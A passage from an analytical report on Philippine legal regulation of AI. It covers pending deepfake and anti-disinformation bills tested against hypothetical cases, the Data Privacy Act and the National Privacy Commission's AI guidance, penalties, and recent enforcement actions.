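The rule on companies is more significant. A company that knowingly or negligently let others use its AI system for crime would be liable, Menon reports, whereas the corporate clause of the cybercrime law covers crimes committed for the company's own benefit. Negligence is easy to see in an app advertised for undressing people in photographs, but much harder to judge when a company releases a general image model for anyone to download and cannot control how people use it. Menon expects the rule to make companies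 build in safeguards. That seems likely for companies with offices or assets in the Philippines, but less so for an anonymous developer abroad.

### The anti-disinformation bill of 2026

HB 9465, the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, merges 16 bills. According to Bulatlat, the House passed it on second reading on 26 May 2026, the same day the committee report reached the Committee on Rules. Manila Bulletin's *House OKs anti-fake news, troll farms bill on 3rd reading* (2026) reported that it passed third reading on 3 June by 286 votes to 3, with seven abstentions. GMA News' *House OKs bill punishing fake news peddlers with prison term, P2M fine* gives the same vote but no abstentions. HB 9465 was on the priority list that the President and congressional leaders agree on, which probably helps explain why it moved much faster than the general AI bills.

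The bill would impose 6 to 12 years in prison and a fine of ₱500,000 to ₱2 million on people who knowingly spread false information with intent to cause "verifiable public harm" or threaten national security. It also covers AI-generated or manipulated images, videos and audio released without disclosure to mislead the public. Cepeda (2026) reports in *Fake news bill in Philippines* that a conviction requires both knowledge that the information is false and a specific intent to cause harm. It is uncertain whether that test also applies to the AI clause. If it does, an unlabelled deepfake made only to fool people would not be a crime under the bill.

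Platforms would need an office or legal entity in the country, a system for reporting unlawful content and a way for users to appeal removals. Very large platforms could face penalties of up to 6% of their annual Philippine revenue, according to Manila Bulletin's *Fake news peddlers beware* (2026).

The bill was pending in the Senate in August 2026. Cepeda reported that the committee on public information and mass media had lost its chair in a leadership change in June and had not begun to discuss the Senate's own bills on the subject.

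During the delay, 67 newsrooms and more than 80 journalists signed a statement against the bill led by the Movement for Media Safety Philippines. Their main objection is that the state would decide what is false. Human Rights Watch's *Philippines* (2026) called the language vague and overly broad and asked legislators to withdraw the bill. Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center, a think tank in Manila, told Cepeda that phrases such as "materially assists" leave room for abuse. He compared the bill with the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020, which also set a demanding test of intent. He said the authorities had since used that act to prosecute government critics.

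The sponsors answer that the bill protects satire, journalism, whistleblowing and criticism of officials. Liking or reposting something would be a crime only if prosecutors proved that the person knowingly and materially took part in disinformation. Majority Leader Sandro Marcos, the President's son and the bill's lead author, called the concerns "actually very valid" but said "we are not here to censor anyone".

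These safeguards would help a defendant at trial, but they would do less for a blogger who spends two years and her savings to win an acquittal. Daduya's comparison suggests that this is the more realistic danger. The objection applies less to the AI clause than to the rest of the bill. An official who rules on a claim about government spending may be taking a side in a political dispute, but whether a senator spoke the words in a video is usually a question of fact. Congress could pass a narrow rule on undisclosed deepfakes without creating the wider offence.

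### A faked video of a candidate

Alexander Ramos, head of the government's Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center, asked Congress in April 2024 to speed up passage of a deepfake bill because existing law did not cover some deepfakes, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC urges Congress to accelerate passage of 'deepfake' regulation bill* (2024). His claim is right for some kinds of deepfake but not others.

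An AI-generated video of President Marcos taking illegal drugs went viral in 2024, Fortune (2025) reported. If an anonymous account posted a fake video of a mayoral candidate taking a bribe five weeks before the 2028 election, HB 250 would cover it as a deepfake meant to defame and deceive, and SB 1714 would cover it as a threat to the democratic process. HB 9465 would cover it if prosecutors could prove intent to cause public harm. HB 3425 has the most specific clause, which covers deepfakes made within 60 days of an election to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive voters. That period includes the whole 45-day campaign for local office, but not the first month of the 90-day campaign for president and senator.

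This video is already a crime. It falsely accuses a real person of bribery, which is libel, and the cybercrime law punishes online libel. The Commission on Elections (Comelec) also banned deepfakes and required candidates to disclose AI in campaign material, but it wrote those rules for the 2025 elections and would need new ones for 2028.

Slow enforcement is a bigger problem than gaps in what the law covers. Even when Comelec bans deepfakes and the cybercrime centre detects one, a takedown request takes a while, an official named De Guzman said in ABS-CBN's *Legislators, gov’t urged to enact regulations to avert 'widespread' deepfake disruption*. A libel conviction in 2030 would come too late to change the election result.

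In November 2026 the House Committee on Suffrage and Electoral Reforms, led by Adiong, approved a substitute bill on social media and AI in elections, pending style edits. Comelec is studying whether to make AI disinformation against candidates an election offence that could lead to disqualification, according to Radyo Pilipinas' *Regulasyon sa social media at AI sa eleksyon, aprubado na sa komite* (2026). The threat of disqualification would deter rival candidates, but not anonymous users or the foreign troll networks that worry Adiong.

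### A labelled satirical clip

Suppose a comedian posts a fake video of a senator singing about his own unexplained wealth, with "AI parody" written across the top. HB 9465 protects satire, and HB 250 exempts it if the label is adequate. This label is inadequate because HB 250 also requires a spoken disclosure on video and a description of what was altered. The comedian would lose the exemption, but he would probably still avoid liability because he did not intend to deceive or harm anyone.

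The Senate bills are stricter about how deepfakes are labelled. SB 758 and SB 1714 require a spoken statement, readable text at the top of the image for the whole video, and a visible link or icon, MEXC reports. A sound recording longer than two minutes would need a new spoken warning every two minutes, which would make most jokes less effective. The 24-hour takedown rule in SB 758 could also hurt the comedian. If the senator complained, a cautious platform might well remove the clip before anyone considered whether it was satire.

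HB 5558 would remove the exemption for satire if the imitation is misinformation that could harm someone's reputation. Good political satire often harms reputations, so a court would have to decide whether an obvious joke can be misinformation. SB 782 could be worse for comedians because its offence depends on consent, which a senator they mock will not give.

Under current law, his main risk is an online libel complaint. No general law requires him to label the clip. HB 250 would punish anyone else who removed the label and reposted the video as genuine, which is one of the bill's more useful provisions.

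### A sexual image of a private person

HB 250 deals badly with deepfake pornography that is labelled as fake. If a man uses an app to make a nude image of a former classmate and sends it to a group chat marked "AI", the label is inadequate because it does not describe what he altered. The labelling offence would apply if prosecutors proved that he meant to harm her, but he could avoid it by adding that he had used an app to fake the nudity. The more serious offence requires defamation, deception, fraud or incitement, and he could argue that nobody in the chat thought the picture was real. The label does not make the image any less humiliating for her. The actress Angel Aquino, a victim of deepfake pornography, told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that "it was dehumanizing".

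Bills based on consent fit this case better. SB 758 and SB 1714 would apply to the man because the woman never agreed, and HB 3425 expressly covers nudity and sexual conduct without consent. HB 807, Rep. Robert Nazal's Take It Down Act, deals directly with sexual material and would punish making or distributing it with up to 12 years in prison, or 20 if the victim is a minor. Victims could also sue for damages in confidential proceedings, according to The Post's *House Bill Targets AI-Generated Deepfakes with Jail Time, Fines* (2025).

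Existing law covers part of this case. The Anti-Photo and Video Voyeurism Act of 2009 punishes people who record someone's private parts or sexual activity without consent, or who share such recordings. The man's image is not a recording of her body, so a prosecutor would struggle to apply that law. The Safe Spaces Act of 2019 fits better because its ban on gender-based online sexual harassment covers sharing sexual photos or videos without the victim's consent and posting lies to damage her reputation. That ban would probably apply to the man because he sent the image, but not if he had kept it to himself.

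MEXC reports that amendments to the Safe Spaces Act on AI-based sexual abuse passed in January 2025, but it does not specify which chamber passed them. If only one did, the amendments lapsed that June.

If the classmate were a child, the 2022 law against online child sexual abuse would apply, because it covers computer-generated images as well as real ones. The House voted 284 to 0 on 2 June 2026 to pass HB 9461, which would expand those protections and addresses AI-generated content and deepfakes, according to Tempo's *House passes child online safety and right to information bills*.

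## What the National Privacy Commission already requires of AI systems

Companies that use AI on Filipinos' personal data already have to follow the Congress of the Philippines' *Data Privacy Act of 2012* (2012), a general privacy law that doesn't mention AI. It regulates the "processing" of personal information, which means any operation on it, from collection and storage to use and destruction. Personal information is anything that lets its holder identify someone, alone or combined with other data. A lender is processing an applicant's records whether it runs them through a neural network or has a clerk look them up. Most duties fall on the "personal information controller", the person or organisation that decides how and why to process the data.

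The Act also created the National Privacy Commission (NPC), which would have a seat on AIDA's board under HB 7396. *NPC Advisory No. 2024-04*, issued on 19 December 2024, explains how the Act applies to AI. The commission considers the Act technology-neutral and applies it to the development and deployment of AI systems, "including its training and testing", so a developer can violate the Act before anyone uses the model.

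Unlike HB 7396, the Act has a clause on companies abroad. Section 6 covers processing abroad of data about Philippine citizens or residents if the company doing it has a link with the country, such as a branch or a contract made there. The American company behind the Surigao chatbot could fall under this clause.

### What binds and what guides

The Act, its implementing rules and the NPC's circulars bind companies, while an advisory only interprets them. But the NPC tied most of the duties in its AI advisory to a section of the Act or the rules, so a company that ignores the advisory will usually also breach a binding requirement. One exception is the "dedicated AI ethics board", which the advisory lists among suitable governance mechanisms. The Act doesn't mention such a board, and the NPC would probably struggle to fine a small firm just for not having one.

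The most concrete binding rule is in the National Privacy Commission's *NPC Circular No. 2022-04* (2022). Small organisations often do not have to register their data systems, but a system that uses personal data for automated decision-making or profiling must "in all instances" be on the NPC's register. The company must register it within 20 days of launch and state its lawful basis, how long it keeps the data, the "methods and logic" of the processing and the decisions that could follow. Profiling includes any automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's performance or behaviour, so credit scoring counts.

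The country therefore already has a register that includes many AI systems. The Surigao programmer probably does not have to register a chatbot that answers questions about room rates, because it does not evaluate the guests. If it began to predict which guests would pay more, someone would have to register it. Registration does not mean approval, and the circular treats the certificate only as proof of registration, not as verification of what the company wrote.

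Another circular, 2023-04, deals with consent. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025), companies should obtain consent when a decision that significantly affects someone is based solely on automated processing. The guide lists exceptions for legal obligations and for steps a person requests before entering into a contract. The market vendor in Iloilo asked for a loan, so her lender could probably rely on the contract exception.

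The Data Privacy Act gives people the right to demand information about an automated process that was the sole basis for a significant decision about them, and to dispute errors in their data. The National Privacy Commission's advisory adds a way to contest the decision, and several pending bills would put that into law.

### A call centre that scores its agents

An American hospitality company with a call centre in the Philippines wanted to use an outside supplier's AI software to identify which agents needed coaching. The software would analyse call recordings and emails for behaviour and sentiment, then score and rank the agents. The company asked the National Privacy Commission whether this was legal, and the commission's policy office replied in May 2024 in *Advisory Opinion No. 2024-005*.

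The company needed a lawful basis and proposed "legitimate interest", one of the six that the Act allows for ordinary personal information. Under the NPC's three-part test, the company must establish a specific and lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interest must not override people's fundamental rights. The NPC accepted that scoring agents to improve service could be a legitimate interest. It also told the company to use the data only for purposes it had declared to the agents.

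Legitimate interest is not a basis for processing sensitive information, such as age, health or ethnic origin, because section 13 of the Act lists separate grounds for such information and does not include it. If the software used an agent's age or inferred an illness from her voice, the company would need another ground, most likely her consent.

The AI advisory came out seven months after the opinion, and the company would now have to consider its other duties too.

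**Transparency.** The company must be able to explain in plain language the purpose of the scoring, the factors and inputs the system considers, the risks, the expected output, the effect on agents and how they can dispute it. A notice that "calls may be recorded for quality" would not be enough. The advisory does not clearly entitle an agent to know why she scored 62 on a particular call.

**Accountability.** The company remains responsible for what the supplier does on its behalf and must keep documents showing how it complies. If the supplier also used the recordings to train a product for other customers, it would be pursuing its own purpose and would probably become a controller itself.

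**Human intervention.** When automated decisions pose a significant risk to people's rights, someone with "the necessary competence and authority" must be able to intervene, and the people affected must be able to contest the decision. This rule probably doesn't cover a suggestion that a call-center agent take a course on handling complaints. It would surely cover dismissing the lowest-ranked tenth of agents, and a supervisor who signed the list without listening to any calls would not satisfy it.

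**Fairness.** The company must look for systemic, human and statistical bias and limit its effects. Software trained mostly on speakers from Manila might score agents with Visayan accents too low. The company could have supervisors grade a sample of calls without seeing the software's scores, then check whether the software scored one group lower than the supervisors did. But that comparison may require data on ethnic origin, which is sensitive, and the advisory does not explain how to reconcile checking for bias with the rules on sensitive data.

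The fairness duty also bans "AI washing", which the NPC defines as overstating the role of AI to the detriment of the people whose data are involved. The ban would cover a manager who adjusted the ranking by hand and told agents that "the AI decided", but not a start-up that exaggerated its AI only to investors.

Personal data must be **accurate** and current, so the company would have to fix a call logged under the wrong agent's name. This duty concerns the data that go into the system. It is less clear whether an agent could call a low score "inaccurate" when the recording was hers and the only error was in how the software scored it.

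**Data minimisation.** Companies must by default leave out personal data that are unlikely to improve the system. The hospitality company listed addresses among its data, but an agent's address seems unlikely to help score her calls.

### When an agent objects

The company told the NPC that its privacy team would weigh each objection and let an agent opt out unless the company's interests outweighed hers. The NPC agreed that this decision belonged to the company, "and not the NPC".

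That answer fits poorly with the rule that the National Privacy Commission quotes just before it. Under a 2021 advisory, a company that receives an objection must stop processing the data unless it has a ground other than consent or legitimate interest, or a compelling reason to continue. A company that relies only on legitimate interest therefore should not be able to continue simply by deciding that its interest is stronger. Employers can continue more easily, because the implementing rules allow processing that is "necessary or desirable" in an employment relationship, and most employers could argue that scoring is desirable.

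The opinion expressly does not settle anyone's rights. After the company makes its decision, the agent can still complain to the NPC, which can investigate, adjudicate and award compensation.

### Data already in a training set

Suppose the agent resigns and asks the company to erase her recordings, which the supplier has already used to train the scoring model. Deleting the files is simple, but removing their effect on the model is harder, because her calls slightly changed millions of numerical parameters and nobody can pick out her share. Retraining the model without her calls would remove it, but could be expensive.

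The National Privacy Commission says people can exercise their rights before, during and after an AI system's training, and the presence of their data in a training set does not automatically make a request unreasonable. If a company cannot fully carry out an objection, correction or erasure, it must explain why and achieve the intended effect "as far as possible" by other means, such as leaving the person's calls out of the next training run. A company that never built a way to handle requests cannot claim that they are unreasonable.

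The advisory may go further than the Act here. Section 16 lets people have data removed from a controller's "filing system", which the Act defines as a set structured so that information about a particular person is readily accessible. A folder of recordings fits that definition, but a model's parameters arguably do not. People must also prove a reason for removal, such as that the data are false, unlawfully obtained or no longer necessary. A developer could use both points to resist an order to retrain a model.

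Organisations also need a lawful basis to collect and use personal data from the public web. The National Privacy Commission's *Guidelines on Data Scraping of Publicly Available Personal Data* (2026) do not mention AI, but Baker McKenzie notes that they matter to organisations that collect public data for it. A company that scrapes personal data must define its purpose, notify people, assess the privacy risks and limit bias in how it uses the data. Scraping is unauthorised if it breaks a website's terms or bypasses technical barriers, and a company that buys scraped data must check how the seller got it.

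The guidelines also prohibit scraping sensitive information without one of the grounds in section 13. This could be a serious problem for developers of language models, because ordinary web pages often include people's ages, religions and schools. The Act excludes information processed for research purposes, but it is uncertain whether that covers training a commercial model.

### Fines and prison terms

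| Breach | Sanction |
|---|---|
| Processing personal information without consent or legal authority | 1 to 3 years in prison and a fine of ₱500,000 to ₱2 million |
| The same, with sensitive information | 3 to 6 years and ₱500,000 to ₱4 million |
| Processing for an unauthorised purpose | 18 months to 5 years and ₱500,000 to ₱1 million |
| The same, with sensitive information | 2 to 7 years and ₱500,000 to ₱2 million |
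| Breach of a privacy principle or right, up to 1,000 people affected | Administrative fine of 0.25% to 2% of annual gross income |
| The same, more than 1,000 people affected | Administrative fine of 0.5% to 3% of annual gross income |
| Failure to register a system or its automated decisions | Administrative fine of ₱50,000 to ₱200,000 |

Only a court can impose the Act's prison terms, but the NPC can recommend prosecution to the Department of Justice. When a company commits an offence, the penalty falls on officers who took part in the crime or allowed it through gross negligence. Offences that involve at least 100 people carry the maximum penalty, and most commercial AI systems would easily reach that number.

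The NPC imposes administrative fines itself under Circular 2022-01. Its *Draft Guidelines on Administrative Fines* (2022) had already proposed the range of 0.5% to 3% of gross income. The final circular also caps the total fine for a single act at ₱5 million, according to Baker McKenzie. A company with a gross income of ₱1 billion reaches that cap at the lowest rate, so every company with a higher income would pay the same amount for a breach that affects more than 1,000 people. The commission wanted fines to be "dissuasive", but a large bank or platform could treat ₱5 million as a minor cost. An order to stop processing data is a much greater threat because it can close down a product.

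### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The NPC used that power against Tools for Humanity, a company that scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to verify that they are human. The NPC began investigating in February 2025 and issued a cease-and-desist order on 23 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Privacy Commission issued cease and desist order against Tools for Humanity*. GMA News reported that the NPC found that paying people for scans was undue influence and that collecting iris data was excessive for the purpose.

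The OECD's *Philippines Halts AI Iris-Scanning Over Data Privacy Violations* (2025) classifies this as an AI case because the Orb uses AI to process biometric data. But the NPC's objections would also apply to a company that collected the scans without AI. The case is good evidence that privacy law can stop an AI product, though it only weakly indicates how the NPC would judge a biased score or a refusal to retrain a model.

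In August 2026 the NPC warned that using real people's faces in AI-generated images or videos counts as processing personal data, according to MLex's *Philippines' privacy watchdog warns over AI likenesses* (2026). Anyone who makes or shares such media without a lawful basis may face criminal, civil and administrative liability. The woman whose former classmate faked a nude image of her may therefore have another complaint against him, even if he labelled the image. He might reply that the Act does not treat individuals as controllers when they use data for personal affairs, but that argument looks weak once he has sent the image to a group chat. The comedian who mocked a senator has a better defence, since the Act excludes artistic purposes.

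The commission has also been adding more general guidance. Baker McKenzie describes its Advisory 2025-02 as covering privacy at every stage of a system's life, from planning to maintenance. In August 2026 the commission consulted for five days on rules that would clarify when privacy impact assessments are mandatory, according to CADE's *Philippines consults on updated privacy impact assessment guidelines* (2026).

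In December 2026 the NPC ordered 11 government bodies, including DICT, to explain why they had not submitted full reports on data breaches, according to Newsbytes.PH's *NPC flags DICT, PSA, 9 others over missing full data breach reports* (2026). The NPC is itself attached to DICT, so although the orders did not concern AI, they suggest that an AI commission attached to DICT could also act against it if it had similar legal protection.

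### What the Act does not reach

A flood-warning model trained on rainfall and river levels uses no personal data. If it failed to warn a town in Cagayan, people could die without anyone breaching the Data Privacy Act. The NPC would have no power to test the model beforehand or investigate the failure afterwards.

The Data Privacy Act does not cover every safety fault in an AI system that uses personal data. For example, a hospital could lawfully give a patient's accurate records to an AI system that then recommends a dangerous dose. The NPC could check whether the hospital protected the records and allowed a competent person to intervene. It could not set a standard for how often the recommendations must be right, because privacy law regulates the use of the patient's data, not the quality of medical advice.

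Similarly, the call-centre agent can contest an unfair score, but the Act does not help her if the company replaces her with a voice bot.

The Act also excludes data originally collected from residents of other countries in accordance with those countries' laws, which matters for an outsourcing economy. If the hospitality company's customers live in the United States, the Act would protect the agent's half of a recorded call but probably not the customer's. It also excludes information that public authorities need to carry out their legal functions, which could limit the NPC's control over AI used by the police.

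Other agencies have used different powers where privacy law offered no obvious answer. In January 2026, DICT asked the telecommunications regulator to block the chatbot Grok because it could generate sexual deepfakes of women and minors. The department relied on the Cybercrime Prevention Act, according to SunStar's *DICT blocks AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes* (2026). The government lifted the block six days later, according to DPEX Network's critical opinion piece *PH's AI ban* (2026). In June, DICT and the Civil Service Commission issued rules on AI in government, which also affect private suppliers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Philippines launches responsible AI governance framework* (2026).
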